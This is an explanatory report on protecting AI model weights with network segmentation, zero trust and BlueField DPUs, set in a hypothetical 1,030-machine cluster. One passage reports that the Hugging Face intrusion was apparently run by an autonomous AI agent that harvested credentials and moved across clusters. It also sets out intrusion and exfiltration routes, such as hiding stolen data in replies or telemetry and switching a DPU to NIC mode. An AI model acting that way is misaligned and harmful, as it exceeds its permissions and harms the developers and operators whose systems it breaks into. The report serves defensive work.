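# Network segmentation, zero trust and DPUs for protecting AI model weights

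## What is at risk when one machine in an AI cluster is compromised?

Network segmentation divides a computer network into parts and restricts the traffic between them, so that an intruder who takes over a machine in one part cannot freely reach the rest. Zero trust is a broader design approach in which every user, machine and program must prove its identity and its right to what it requests, wherever the request comes from. Both come from ordinary corporate security. AI developers need them to protect the weights of their trained models, an unusual asset held in clusters of hundreds or thousands of servers that must exchange data at very high speed. A newer element is the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. A DPU can control a server's traffic independently of the server, so in principle it can keep doing so after an intruder has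 taken over the server.

### What the weights are and where copies sit

A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights using an enormous amount of text and other data until the model performs well, and the final weights hold everything the model has learned. In a study of how to secure weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

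Someone who steals a model's weights skips the work of developing the model. RAND counted only two other things the thief needs to run it. One is computing power for inference (running a finished model), which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of one. The other is the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights themselves. The stolen copy runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, and the developer cannot recall it. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

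Copies of a model's weights and training state are large. By the usual arithmetic, given in *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 16-bit weights take 2 bytes per parameter and the full state of a training run takes 14. The full state is larger because the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) also keeps a more precise master copy and two running statistics for every parameter. A model with 500 billion parameters therefore has 1 TB of weights and 7 TB of training state.

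Training spreads the weights well beyond the storage system. Large runs break down often. Han and colleagues cite a 54-day stretch of Meta's Llama 3 training with 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. Training jobs therefore save checkpoints, which are snapshots from which the run can resume. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model.

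A checkpoint usually passes from GPU memory to the host's main memory and then to disk, as *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes. Engineers who want faster saves or faster recovery leave copies along that route. TierCheck keeps recent checkpoint data in the host's own memory and duplicates it in the memory of a neighbouring host in the same rack. The training system in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) saves a 923 GB checkpoint to the training host's own solid-state drive in about 70 seconds. A separate set of weights for serving, about 225 GB, passes layer by layer through one host's main memory on its way to disk. These are sensible engineering choices, but they put weights on machines whose main job is something else. RAND's list of 38 ways to attack weights includes exploiting additional, less secure copies.

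Inference creates the longest-lasting copies of the weights. When a service starts, its software loads the weights from main memory into GPU memory, where they stay unchanged for as long as the service runs. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) contrasts this with training, where the weights keep changing and stay on a few closely managed clusters. Inference copies are numerous, and many are on hardware that the developer rents. They are also in plaintext, because the GPU has to read them for every piece of output. Confidential computing, a hardware feature that shuts other software out of a protected area, restricts who may read GPU memory on the NVIDIA chips that *CloakLM* discusses, but it leaves the contents unencrypted.

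### The cluster's networks

A GPU host is a server with several GPUs. In NVIDIA's April 2026 reference design for clusters of these hosts, each host has eight GPUs with a total of 2,304 GB of GPU memory (NVIDIA, 2026, *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD*), so a single host can hold an entire 1 TB model. Each host also connects to several networks, and an intruder who controls it can try to get into all of them.

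The fastest links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, connect GPUs directly to one another. In the eight-GPU host, these links stay inside the server, but in NVIDIA's larger Vera Rubin NVL72 system, they connect all 72 GPUs in a rack.

The GPU fabric is a separate high-speed network between hosts that the GPUs in a training job use to combine their results. Vendors call its traffic east-west. The fabric depends on RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other's processor. In the design in NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, each host has eight ports on this fabric, through adapters that NVIDIA calls SuperNICs.

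The front-end network connects the hosts to users, storage and other services, and vendors call its traffic north-south. NVIDIA's design uses Ethernet for this network, with two virtual networks on the same physical switches. One carries storage traffic. The other, the in-band management network, connects the job scheduler, the slower storage for home directories and the outside world, including code repositories and the internet. A host reaches both through a BlueField-4 DPU, but its eight GPU fabric ports bypass the DPU. The DPU can therefore filter traffic between a host and the weight store or the internet, but not traffic on the GPU fabric.

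A cluster also has an out-of-band management network, which connects the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) of the hosts and their DPUs with the switches and power equipment. A server's BMC is a small computer on the motherboard that can restart, reconfigure and reflash the server remotely, whatever state its operating system is in. Ordinary users have no reason to be on the management network. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of these management systems can cascade across a whole cluster.

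In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft that sorts all this by function. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, the initial public draft of Special Publication 800-239, divide an AI data centre into four zones, a scheme they adapt from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers:

- The computing zone contains the GPU hosts, together with NVLink and the GPU fabric. Weights in use are here, in GPU memory.
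- The data storage zone contains the disks, file systems and object stores, in tiers that run from fast storage for active jobs to cheap bulk storage for raw data.
- The access zone faces the outside. It authenticates users and administrators, and it hosts an AI gateway, which receives inference requests and passes them to the right servers, as well as the machines that move datasets in and out.
- The management zone runs the job scheduler, configuration, identity services and security monitoring. BMCs connect to it over the out-of-band network.

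Guo and Tomlinson consider the access zone more exposed than its counterpart in a supercomputing centre because it has much more contact with outsiders. The zones show where a boundary would be useful, but a data centre can have all four without restricting any traffic between them.

### From one host to the weight store

A compromised host is a server on which an intruder has full administrator (root) control of the operating system. The intruder can read the memory of every program, copy files and keys, and switch off security software, including any firewall that runs on the host. This is the main argument for moving the firewall onto a DPU. *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026) distinguishes DPUs from simpler programmable network cards by their general-purpose processors and standalone Linux system; NVIDIA's BlueField-3 has up to 16 cores and 32 GiB of memory. *SADRA* (2026)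 explains that when the rules are on the card, the host can submit requests through defined interfaces but cannot change the rules or skip the check. How well this separation holds depends on how the operator has set up the card.

Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine to others inside the same organisation. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques, lists many ways to do this, including exploiting a flaw in a service on a neighbouring machine, hijacking an administrator's open session, and misusing the tools that install software across a network. Often the intruder can log in to the next machine with keys and access tokens from the first. MITRE notes that using legitimate credentials and the system's own tools may be stealthier than installing new tools.

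A machine's blast radius is everything an intruder can read, change or control by compromising it. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses "blast area" for much the same thing and lists reducing it among the benefits of fine-grained segmentation.

An intrusion on an AI cluster might proceed as follows. A job on a research host opens a malicious file, which runs the intruder's code with the job's limited rights. A flaw in the operating system, or in the container software meant to isolate jobs, lets the code gain root access. The intruder then searches memory and disk for credentials such as login keys, job scheduler tokens and storage service keys. If one belongs to an account that can read checkpoints, the intruder uses it to request the model from the storage servers. The request looks normal because it comes from a machine in the cluster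 and carries a valid key. If the host has no such credential, the intruder moves to a machine that does, perhaps a management server. Finally, the intruder copies the files to a machine with an outside connection and sends them out.

An intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, followed the first half of this route. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The intruder then took control of the node, harvested cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder was an autonomous AI agent system that carried out many thousands of separate actions, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later disclosed that its own models were involved. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site, so the case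 is better evidence of the route than of model theft. The cloud security company Wiz describes a 2025 campaign in which intruders did steal models. They targeted clusters that ran Ray, a framework for spreading AI work over many machines, and had left it exposed to the internet. They took cloud tokens, source code and proprietary models, and used the captured clusters to look for more clusters to attack.

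### An example cluster

The damage from a compromise depends heavily on which machine is compromised. As an example, a hypothetical cluster has 1,030 machines and one valuable model, whose weights take up 1 TB.

| Machines | Number | What they hold of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training hosts | 600 | All work on one job; each holds a part of the weights and of the training state |
| Inference hosts | 320 | A full 1 TB copy each, in GPU memory |
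| Research hosts | 80 | Nothing |
| Storage servers | 20 | The finished weights and the checkpoints |
| Management servers | 10 | Nothing, but they control the other machines |

If an intruder were equally likely to land on any of the 1,000 GPU hosts, they would have a 32% chance of finding a complete copy of the weights already in that host's memory. In practice, inference and research hosts are probably more likely entry points than training hosts, because inference hosts process input from strangers all day and research hosts run a lot of new, lightly reviewed code.

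The training hosts are an in-between case. If the job split a single copy of the weights evenly over all 600, each host would hold about 1.7 GB. Most large jobs keep several replicas, which makes each host's share bigger, but one host's memory will still usually contain only a fragment of the model. However, the job has to save checkpoints and read them back after a failure, so training hosts tend to have a working path to the storage servers that hold the whole model, and valid credentials for them. The ten management servers hold no weights, but their compromise may be the most damaging, because whoever controls them can send commands to the other 1,020 machines.

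### Two separate problems

Defenders of such a cluster have two problems, and a measure that solves one can be useless against the other.

One problem is keeping a compromised host away from weights it does not hold, which is what segmentation and zero trust are for. An intruder on one of the 80 research hosts, for example, has to cross the network to reach the model. The defender can refuse each step, such as connecting to a storage server, using a stolen token or logging in to a management server. CISA describes zero trust as a design that presumes breaches will happen and tries to minimise the damage. If a research host can connect only to the services its jobs need, and the credentials on it open nothing else, the damage is limited to roughly the host itself and whatever those services expose to it.

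The other is keeping weights from leaving a host that already holds them. An intruder with root on one of the 320 inference hosts does not need the storage servers, because the full terabyte is on the machine. Segmentation cannot stop root from reading the host's memory, because the read sends no traffic across a segment boundary for a firewall or a DPU to block. Protective software on the host does not solve this either. For example, CloakLM scrambles the layout of weights in GPU memory to hinder outsiders who capture its raw contents, but Jain and colleagues say that an intruder with full control of the host's operating system can defeat any defence of that kind.

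The network can still affect egress, the traffic that leaves a host, a segment or a site. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes an attacker who already has the unencrypted weights on the model server, must send them out over that server's network, and gains far less from part of the model than from all of it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) likewise assumes that the attacker fully controls the inference server. According to that paper, the defender benefits from the large size of the weights and the predictability of what a model server normally computes and sends, while the attacker benefits from the huge number of daily user requests, because stolen data can be hidden in the replies. The operator can restrict or monitor outgoing traffic but cannot block it entirely without shutting down the service.

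## How do segmentation and zero trust limit what that machine can reach?

On a network with no internal boundaries, an intruder on one of the example cluster's research hosts can try to connect to all 1,029 other machines. Each machine that responds gives the intruder a chance to exploit a flaw or use a stolen key. Segmentation reduces the number of machines the intruder can reach. Zero trust adds a check on who is making a request and what it is for, so the machines that are still reachable refuse most of the intruder's requests.

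### From separate networks to single workloads

The coarsest boundary is physical. Two networks with their own switches and cables cannot exchange traffic unless some machine connects to both. In an AI cluster, every GPU host has ports on both the front-end network and the GPU fabric, so an intruder with root on a host can use it as a bridge. Physical separation also requires a second set of equipment, so operators tend to save it for a few networks and divide the rest virtually.

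A virtual local area network (VLAN) turns one set of switches into several logical networks. The switch labels each packet with a VLAN number and delivers it only to ports in that VLAN. A packet must pass through a router to reach another VLAN, and the router can keep a separate routing table for each group of machines. If the research hosts' table has no route to the storage servers, their packets cannot reach those servers. These divisions are inexpensive, but they exist only in the configuration of shared equipment. An intruder who takes over a switch can remove them, and an administrator can undo them by mistakenly assigning a port to the wrong VLAN.

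Most segments need to exchange some traffic with others, so operators place a firewall between them. The firewall checks each connection against a list of permitted source addresses, destination addresses and port numbers (a port number identifies a service on a machine). A sample rule in NIST's *ZTA Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications in Multi-Location Environments* (2023) lets one small block of addresses connect to another only on port 15443.

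A firewall between segments does not filter traffic inside them. If the operator gives each of the example cluster's five kinds of machine its own segment, an intruder on a research host can reach a storage server only if a rule allows it, but can still connect to the other 79 research hosts. CISA calls this scale of division macrosegmentation and gives the example of a traditional network with all the data centre's servers in one segment, where any compromised machine in the organisation can potentially reach them.

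Microsegmentation shrinks the segments until each contains a single machine or workload (a program, or group of programs, that does one job), with a rule for each permitted connection. Rules based on addresses become unmanageable at this scale because the 1,030 machines form more than a million ordered pairs of source and destination. NIST points out that operators often move containers and virtual machines for performance or availability, so their addresses change and the rules need constant revision. Proxies and load balancers also hide the caller's address from the service that receives the call.

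A rule tied to the workload's identity avoids most of this. The rule "Inference servers may read the production model" stays correct whichever machines run the servers, and five kinds of machine give only 25 combinations of caller and destination. Identity rules can also be more specific than address rules. In NIST's example, one service may call another on port 443, but only to read from one named path.

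NIST nevertheless recommends keeping both layers, with fairly static network rules underneath and more changeable identity rules on top. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) explain in *Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST's general account of the subject, that designs relying mainly on identity often let every device onto the network, and an intruder can use that basic connection to map the network or flood services with traffic. Network rules also help when services have bugs. If a storage server has a flaw in the code that runs before it checks the caller's identity, only a network rule will keep a research host from exploiting it.

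### From request to decision

Rose and colleagues separate making an access decision from carrying it out. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a connection or request, and the policy enforcement point, which is in the traffic's path, lets it through or blocks it. If an inference host in the example cluster needs the model's weights, the steps are roughly these:

1. The model server, the program on the host that will run the model, asks to read the weights. Its request reaches an enforcement point in front of the storage servers.
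2. The enforcement point holds the request and sends the details to the decision point, including who is asking and from which machine.
3. A part of the decision point called the policy engine compares the request with the operator's rules. It can also use other information, such as whether the host has its security updates or has recently behaved oddly. It grants or refuses access and logs the decision.
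4. The decision point's other part, the policy administrator, tells the enforcement point to open the connection. It may also issue a credential for this session.
5. The weights pass through the enforcement point to the host. The policy administrator can end the session later, for example when a time limit runs out or monitoring raises an alarm.

Under zero trust, each permission covers one resource for one session, so permission to read the finished model does not let a host read the training checkpoints.

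Rose and colleagues call the area behind each enforcement point the implicit trust zone. They compare it to the gate area of an airport, where passengers who have passed the security checkpoint mix freely and everyone is considered trusted. They recommend making the zone as small as possible because an enforcement point cannot apply rules to traffic that does not pass through it.

In the example cluster, a single gateway in front of all 20 storage servers creates a zone of 20 machines. An intruder who takes over one storage server through a permitted connection can then attack the other 19 without further checks. Giving each server its own gateway reduces the zone to one machine. Shrinking the zone much further is hard because something always remains behind the last checkpoint. For an inference host, this is the host itself, with a terabyte of weights in its GPU memory.

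Zero trust also concentrates power in the decision point. Rose and colleagues warn that a compromised policy administrator could approve access that the rules forbid, and that an outage could stop systems across the whole organisation from connecting. An intruder who can only read the stored rules still learns which accounts are worth stealing. In the example cluster, the decision point would run on the ten management servers, which were already the most damaging machines to lose.

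### Deny by default and proof of identity

Under deny by default, an enforcement point refuses every connection that no rule permits. Allow by default, which permits everything except known dangers, requires the defender to foresee every route an intruder might take. A forgotten rule under deny by default breaks a job, which people notice quickly, but under allow by default it leaves open a path that nobody may notice until an intruder uses it.

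Rules about identity depend on reliable proof of identity. In TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, usually only the website proves who it is. In mutual TLS, both sides do. Each presents a certificate that carries its name and the signature of an authority the other side trusts, and proves that it holds the matching private key without revealing it. The two sides then encrypt everything they send. NIST would ideally have services authenticate each other on every request, but considers this too disruptive to response times, so it accepts authentication at the start of each connection, with a limit on how long the connection may last. The limit is usually the lifetime of the certificate, and can be as short as 15 to 30 minutes.

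A program needs a way to get its first certificate without already having a secret that proves its identity. SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, and SPIRE, the software that implements it, provide one. In *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, Vega (2020) explains that the operator first registers each identity with a central server, along with the conditions a program must meet to receive it. For example, a payments service might have to run on a machine in a certain security group, under a certain service account and from a certain software image. An agent on each host proves to the server which machine it is on. When a program asks for its identity, the agent collects facts about the program from the operating system and the container software. If they match the conditions, the agent generates a private key, which never crosses the network, and the server signs a certificate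 for it.

These certificates last an hour by default, and the agent replaces them automatically. An intruder who copies a key to another machine can therefore use it only briefly. The short lifetime helps much less while the intruder still controls the host, because the agent there keeps supplying new certificates. SPIRE establishes who a caller is, but other software has to decide what that caller is authorised to do.

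### A policy for one inference host

Suppose the operator of the example cluster writes the following policy for each of the 320 inference hosts and enforces it where someone with root access to the host cannot change it.

| Flow | Rule | What an intruder with root can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in | The AI gateway may open connections to the model server, using mutual TLS. The host may reply on those connections but may not open its own. | Read users' prompts, alter the replies, hide stolen data in them, or attack the gateway with malformed ones |
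| Weights from storage | The host may read one named model for 15 minutes after the job scheduler starts the service. The path then closes. | Read that model and probe the storage servers for flaws while the path is open; try to get it reopened later |
| Telemetry out | The host may send logs and measurements to one collector, up to a fixed rate. | Send false readings, hide stolen data in them, or attack the collector |
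| Everything else | The enforcement point refuses the connection and logs the attempt. | Keep trying, at the risk of setting off an alert |

If the telemetry collector runs on one of the management servers, the host can open connections to 21 machines during start-up (20 storage servers and the collector) and to one machine afterwards. On an undivided network, it could open connections to 1,029. A real host would probably also need to look up names, set its clock and renew its certificates, and each of these adds a row to the table and a destination for the intruder to attack. The policy covers only the front-end network, because the GPU fabric and the BMC have separate connections.

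Fifteen minutes is a reasonable window for loading the weights, since a terabyte takes a little over eight minutes at 2 GB per second. If the host can reopen the path by restarting its own model server, an intruder with root can do the same, so the decision point should first confirm with the scheduler that it ordered the restart. A timer should also close the path, because a compromised host could never report that it has finished loading.

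Closing the path protects the checkpoints, any other models in the store and the software on the storage servers, which the intruder could otherwise take their time attacking. It cannot protect the copy already on the host.

Replies to users are the hardest flow to restrict. The enforcement point can require that they go only to the gateway, but it cannot easily detect stolen data inside them. Limiting the volume of outgoing traffic is a separate defence. Telemetry can also carry stolen data, though less of it. An intruder with root can falsify telemetry too, so the enforcement point's own record of refused connections is better evidence of an intrusion than anything the host reports.

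The same approach is much more effective on a research host. Most research jobs don't need the production weights, so the operator can leave out the storage row for that model.

### Stolen credentials and borrowed identities

Network rules can fail even when every firewall works as intended. Suppose the research hosts may connect to the storage servers to read public datasets, and the same servers hold the checkpoints. A researcher has left a training job's access token in a script on a research host, and the intruder uses it to request a checkpoint. The firewall allows the connection because research hosts may use that service on that port. The storage server accepts the token because it is genuine and works from any segment of the cluster.

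Rafian and Batchelor (2026), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, report that attackers commonly steal access tokens from compromised containers and use them to move across clusters and into cloud services. The intruder at Hugging Face also moved between clusters after harvesting credentials.

The defender can put checkpoints and datasets behind different storage services, so that a network rule can distinguish them. The storage service can require a certificate that identifies the calling workload, and reject a training token sent by a research job. Vega recommends certificates over tokens wherever possible, because anyone who intercepts a token can replay it. A certificate is useless without its private key, which stays on the host that uses it.

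Identity checks have a different weakness. They cannot distinguish a legitimate workload from an intruder who has taken over its host. Rose and colleagues note that an attacker with a human resources employee's credentials and work computer may still be able to open the employee database. An intruder with root access to a server is in much the same position. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, advises organisations to assume that anyone who gains root on a host has compromised every workload identity available there, although it has not seen attackers use the technique it demonstrated.

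The defender can still limit which identities those are. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, the agent on each host receives only the registration entries the server has authorised for it. A research host should therefore be unable to obtain a training job's identity, as long as the operator registers identities narrowly and the scheduler never places research and training jobs on the same machine.

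Rose and colleagues also expect a context-aware policy engine to catch some of these intruders by refusing requests that do not fit an account's usual pattern. This is plausible for an inference host that suddenly requests checkpoints, but much less reassuring for a training host. Meta's Llama 3 run was interrupted almost nine times a day, and if a job reads its whole checkpoint after each interruption, another full read by an intruder would look ordinary.

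It would help more to let each training host read only its own share of the checkpoint. The storage service could enforce this using the scheduler's list of which host has which part. If the job splits a single copy of the example model's 7 TB of training state evenly over all 600 training hosts, each share is about 12 GB, so an intruder on one host would get about one six-hundredth of the checkpoint. This rule adds work whenever a host fails, because its replacement needs permission to read the missing share before the job can continue.

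### Where to put the enforcement point

NIST requires enforcement points to be impossible to bypass, verifiable and independent of the application's code. Many common designs don't meet this standard once an intruder has root. One example is the sidecar, a small proxy that runs next to a program and checks all its traffic. Because it is independent of the program, it can limit the damage from a bug there. But it runs on the same operating system, so an intruder with root can switch it off or route traffic around it.

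CISA lists several places to enforce segmentation, including network devices, software on each machine and the hypervisor, the layer that runs virtual machines. The table adds the DPU and compares these places by what an intruder must compromise to remove the restriction.

| Location | What the intruder must compromise | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the host, such as an agent, a host firewall or a sidecar | The host's operating system, which the intruder already controls | Offers little protection after a root compromise |
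| Hypervisor | The hypervisor itself, by breaking out of the virtual machine or through its management system | Exists only where jobs run in virtual machines |
| Switch | The switch's operating system or the system that configures it | Works mainly with addresses and ports, and cannot tell which program sent the traffic |
| Central firewall | The firewall or its management console | Checks only the traffic that the operator routes through it |
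| DPU | The DPU's own operating system or its management system, provided that the host cannot administer the card | Covers only traffic through its own ports, which in NVIDIA's design excludes the GPU fabric |

Software on the host has the best information because it can identify the program and user behind each connection, but it is also the easiest for an intruder to remove. A central firewall is much harder for the intruder to reach, but every packet it checks has to travel through it. If all 320 inference hosts restart together and load 1 TB each through one firewall that handles 400 gigabits per second, loading takes at least 6,400 seconds, or about an hour and three-quarters, which is far longer than the 15-minute window in the policy above. Enforcement at each host's own switch port or DPU spreads the load and also covers traffic between hosts in the same segment.

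An operator can also enforce rules at the destination. Rose and colleagues describe designs that divide the enforcement point between an agent on the requesting machine and a gateway in front of the resource. An intruder with root on an inference host can disable the agent, but the gateway at the storage servers keeps working. The gateway is the simplest protection for the weight store, and it needs no special hardware in the GPU hosts. It does not restrict what the compromised host sends elsewhere. That requires a control on the host's own connections that keeps working after an intruder takes over the operating system.

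All five locations depend on a central system where the operator manages the rules. An intruder who takes over that system can rewrite the rules without attacking any enforcement point.

### Planning the rules and keeping them current

RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a list for AI systems, includes the item "Segment networks to isolate sensitive infrastructure" and another on segmentation in cloud training environments. Implementing such an item can take a great deal of work. According to the NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), the US defence department's zero trust strategy contains 152 activities, which the NSA arranges in five phases.

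For microsegmentation alone, CISA recommends four phases, which an organisation repeats for one application or group of machines at a time:

1. Identify candidates. The organisation lists its systems and chooses what to segment next. CISA suggests that beginners might choose something easy and move on to critical systems once they have experience.
2. Identify dependencies. Staff find everything that the candidate needs in order to work, and everything that needs the candidate.
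3. Determine the policy. Staff compare possible rules and choose a set that lets the work continue, taking account of security and the effort of maintaining the rules.
4. Deploy the policy. Staff test the rules before enforcing them, and keep watching afterwards for anything they have broken.

If an AI developer starts with the easiest segments, which makes sense for an ordinary office network, its most valuable segment, the weight store, stays open for longest. A reasonable compromise might be to put a coarse boundary around the weight store immediately and practise fine-grained rules elsewhere. One agency that CISA worked with took a similar approach, separating large environments such as the data centre and its users before creating finer segments.

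Finding the dependencies is often the slowest part. NIST observes that organisations often do not know all the legitimate connections their systems make, and suggests basing the first rules on a record of actual traffic. CISA recommends testing in a permissive mode, in which the enforcement point reports violations but lets the traffic through, so that staff can find any connections they missed.

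Both methods have weaknesses. A record of two quiet weeks will not include the connections that a training job makes only when recovering from a major storage failure. If an intruder is already on the network, the record may include the intruder's connections, and the new rules could permit them. Permissive mode raises alerts but blocks nothing, so it will not stop an intruder if the operator never leaves it for fear of breaking jobs.

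The fear is understandable. All 600 training hosts in the example cluster work on one job, and if a missing rule keeps one of them from making a connection it needs, the whole job may stop. With eight GPUs in each host, an hour's stoppage wastes 4,800 GPU-hours.

Mahto and Singh (2025), in *Hard-Earned Lessons in Access Control at Scale*, describe the work involved in running zero trust access control at LinkedIn. Their team put internal applications behind a central proxy that checks both the user and the device. Issuing, renewing and revoking certificates for thousands of devices required heavy automation, and some older tools could not use mutual TLS without custom work. They found that detailed, real-time logs must be in place before access is denied by default, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a refusal is a mistake. Everything else came to depend on the proxy, so they recommend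 backup login methods and separate emergency routes for administrators in case it fails. In an AI cluster, these emergency routes would be attractive to an intruder, so they need rules at least as strict as those on the main route.

Rules also go out of date. Mahto and Singh report that static network rules at large scale tend to become either brittle or too permissive. CISA says fine-grained segments are harder to develop and maintain than coarse ones, and recommends reviewing the rules periodically and updating them with every software deployment. Data also moves outside the boundary drawn around it. Mahto and Singh mention test systems that contain data copied from production. Similarly, a research team in an AI cluster might get a week's access to a checkpoint for an experiment. If the access has no expiry date and nobody deletes the team's copy, then a year later the research hosts can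 still reach the weight store, and a machine that is supposed to hold no weights still has a set.

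## How does a DPU enforce the limits when the host is hostile?

The policy for the example cluster's inference hosts works only if an intruder with root on a host cannot change or bypass it, so a firewall in the host's own operating system cannot enforce it. The intruder could switch the firewall off, or could leave its rules in place and add code to the kernel (the core of the operating system) that sends packets around them. In the second case, the firewall's settings would still look normal to anyone who checked them.

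The reference monitor is an old computer security standard for a component that can withstand a hostile host. A reference monitor is always invoked (every request has to go through it), tamper-resistant (the programs it restricts cannot change it) and small enough for people to verify that it works. *SADRA* attributes only the first two properties to programmable network cards, assuming that the attacker controls all of the host's software but none of the card's. Whether a particular DPU qualifies as a reference monitor depends on which connections run through it, who can administer it and how much software it runs.

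### The path of a packet

NVIDIA's BlueField-3 has the most public documentation of any DPU. According to *XenoFlow* (2025), a study of load balancing on the card, all traffic passes through dedicated packet-processing hardware, and the card's Arm cores receive only the packets that this hardware sends them.

The hardware includes an embedded switch, which connects the host's interface, the Arm cores and the card's network ports. A virtual switch, which is a program on the Arm cores, controls it. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes how the two work together. If the model server on an inference host opens a connection to a storage server, the packets travel as follows:

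1. The host's operating system gives the first packet to what looks like an ordinary network card.
2. The embedded switch searches its rules for one that matches the packet. The connection is new, so it finds none and sends the packet to the Arm cores.
3. The packet arrives at a representor, a port on the Arm side that stands for the host's interface. The virtual switch compares the packet with the operator's policy.
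4. If the policy forbids the connection, the virtual switch drops the packet. If the policy allows it, the virtual switch forwards the packet and writes a rule for this flow (the packets of one connection) into the embedded switch.
5. The remaining packets match the new rule, and the embedded switch forwards them without involving the Arm cores.

NVIDIA calls the route through the Arm cores the slow path and the route through the embedded switch alone the fast path. The fast path makes filtering practical because, after a single decision in software, the card can forward a terabyte of weights in hardware. According to *XenoFlow*, the table that holds the virtual switch's hardware rules has 15 groups of 256K entries, or nearly four million. An inference host with one gateway, 20 storage servers and one telemetry collector needs very few of them.

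A disadvantage is that a flow can outlast its permission. When the 15-minute window for loading weights closes, the virtual switch must also remove the hardware rule, or the transfer will continue at full speed. Under NVIDIA's published settings, its virtual switch deletes a hardware rule after 20 seconds without traffic and waits at most five seconds before rechecking the others. At 2 GB per second, a five-second delay would let through 10 GB, or 1% of the example model.

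The DPU therefore checks all traffic through its own ports, but not traffic on the GPU fabric or through any extra network card in the server.

### Before the rules load

Firewalls are vulnerable during start-up. If the card forwarded traffic before its rules were ready, an intruder could restart the server repeatedly and send data out during each gap. BlueField blocks the host's network access until the virtual switch has loaded its first rules. The host also cannot load its own driver for the card until the driver running on the card has finished configuring the hardware.

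These first rules are NVIDIA's defaults, however, and NVIDIA notes that the host's traffic starts flowing automatically once they load. An operator who wants to deny traffic by default has to replace them. In one of NVIDIA's 2026 deployment guides, the operator does this by deleting the default virtual switches and creating new ones in "secure" failure mode. A virtual switch in this mode forwards only what its controller has permitted, even if the controller is unavailable. In the alternative mode, a switch that loses its controller acts as an ordinary switch and forwards everything.

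### Who can administer the card

A firewall on separate hardware provides little protection if the host can reconfigure that hardware. Only one of BlueField's three modes is designed for a hostile host.

| Mode | The card's Arm cores | What root on the host can do to the card | Default on |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC mode | Inactive on BlueField-3 | Administer it like any other network card. It has no separate firewall to remove. | SuperNIC models |
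| DPU mode | Active, and in control of the host's traffic | Update its firmware, reset its interfaces and change its mode | DPU models |
| Zero-trust mode | Active, and in control of the host's traffic | Send and receive traffic under the card's rules, plus any management operation the operator has not restricted | None |

NVIDIA classes ordinary DPU mode as "host-trusted", so it is not a security boundary against the host, even though the Arm cores filter everything the host sends. Unless the operator has locked the option, an administrator or an intruder with root on the host can set the card to NIC mode with one configuration command. After a reset, the card becomes a plain network adapter with no virtual switch and no policy. The server's BMC can also make this change in DPU mode, and the operator cannot lock that route.

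Zero-trust mode is a variant of DPU mode that takes the card's administration away from the host. The name is NVIDIA's, and the setting does not authenticate users or authorise requests. It can restrict five operations on the host:

- Taking ownership of a network port on the card.
- Reading the hardware counters, which record the traffic on the physical ports.
- Using the tracer, a tool for debugging the card's firmware.
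- Using RShim, an interface that gives the host access to the registers of the card's own processor. Administrators also use it to install an operating system on the card.
- Flashing new firmware.

RShim and firmware flashing are the most important operations to restrict, since an intruder could use either to replace the software that enforces the policy. The operator can restrict the operations individually, so a card in zero-trust mode may still allow one of them. NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost*, the manual for the tool that sets the restrictions, lists separate options for the first four. It also warns that blocking RShim requires a power cycle, so the interface stays available if the operator runs the command but skips that step.

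The host can never lift the restrictions, whether from its command line or its boot menu, but NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about what can. According to the tool's manual, only the card's own Arm processor can make the change. A table in *Modes of Operation* is consistent with this and lists the DPU's own BMC (a second management computer, separate from the server's) as unable to lift zero-trust mode, but the same page later gives a command for lifting it through that BMC. Until operators have tested this on their own cards, the safe assumption is that anyone with the DPU BMC's password can return control to the host.

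According to the documentation, the host has no supported way to change the card's rules in zero-trust mode with all five restrictions active. It does have one in DPU mode, the factory default for DPU models. NVIDIA bases a broader claim on the host's exclusion than the documentation supports, saying in a developer blog post that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the security policies that BlueField enforces. That claim also depends on the card's software having no exploitable flaws.

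### How rules reach the card

Since the host cannot configure a card in zero-trust mode, the operator has to set the rules from outside the host. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT)* (2025), a reference guide to installing the company's DPU management software on physical servers, describes how. The operator manages each DPU through its BMC, and all management traffic uses a separate out-of-band network. The host appears to have a standard network card and cannot access the card's management functions. In zero-trust terms, the management system is the policy decision point and each DPU is an enforcement point.

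NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN DPU service* (2025) adds a way to distribute network policy without involving the host. The administrator uses the management cluster to define networks, for example a "red" network that contains hosts 1 and 2 and a "blue" one that contains hosts 3 and 4. Central software translates these definitions into a database of forwarding rules. A program on each DPU fetches the rules for its own host and writes them into the DPU's virtual switch.

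The example configuration connects the DPUs to the central database over plain TCP, which doesn't encrypt the rules or authenticate either end. Anyone who gets onto the management network could read the rules or try to impersonate the database. Mutual TLS would be a much better choice for a production cluster, because these rules determine what every host can reach.

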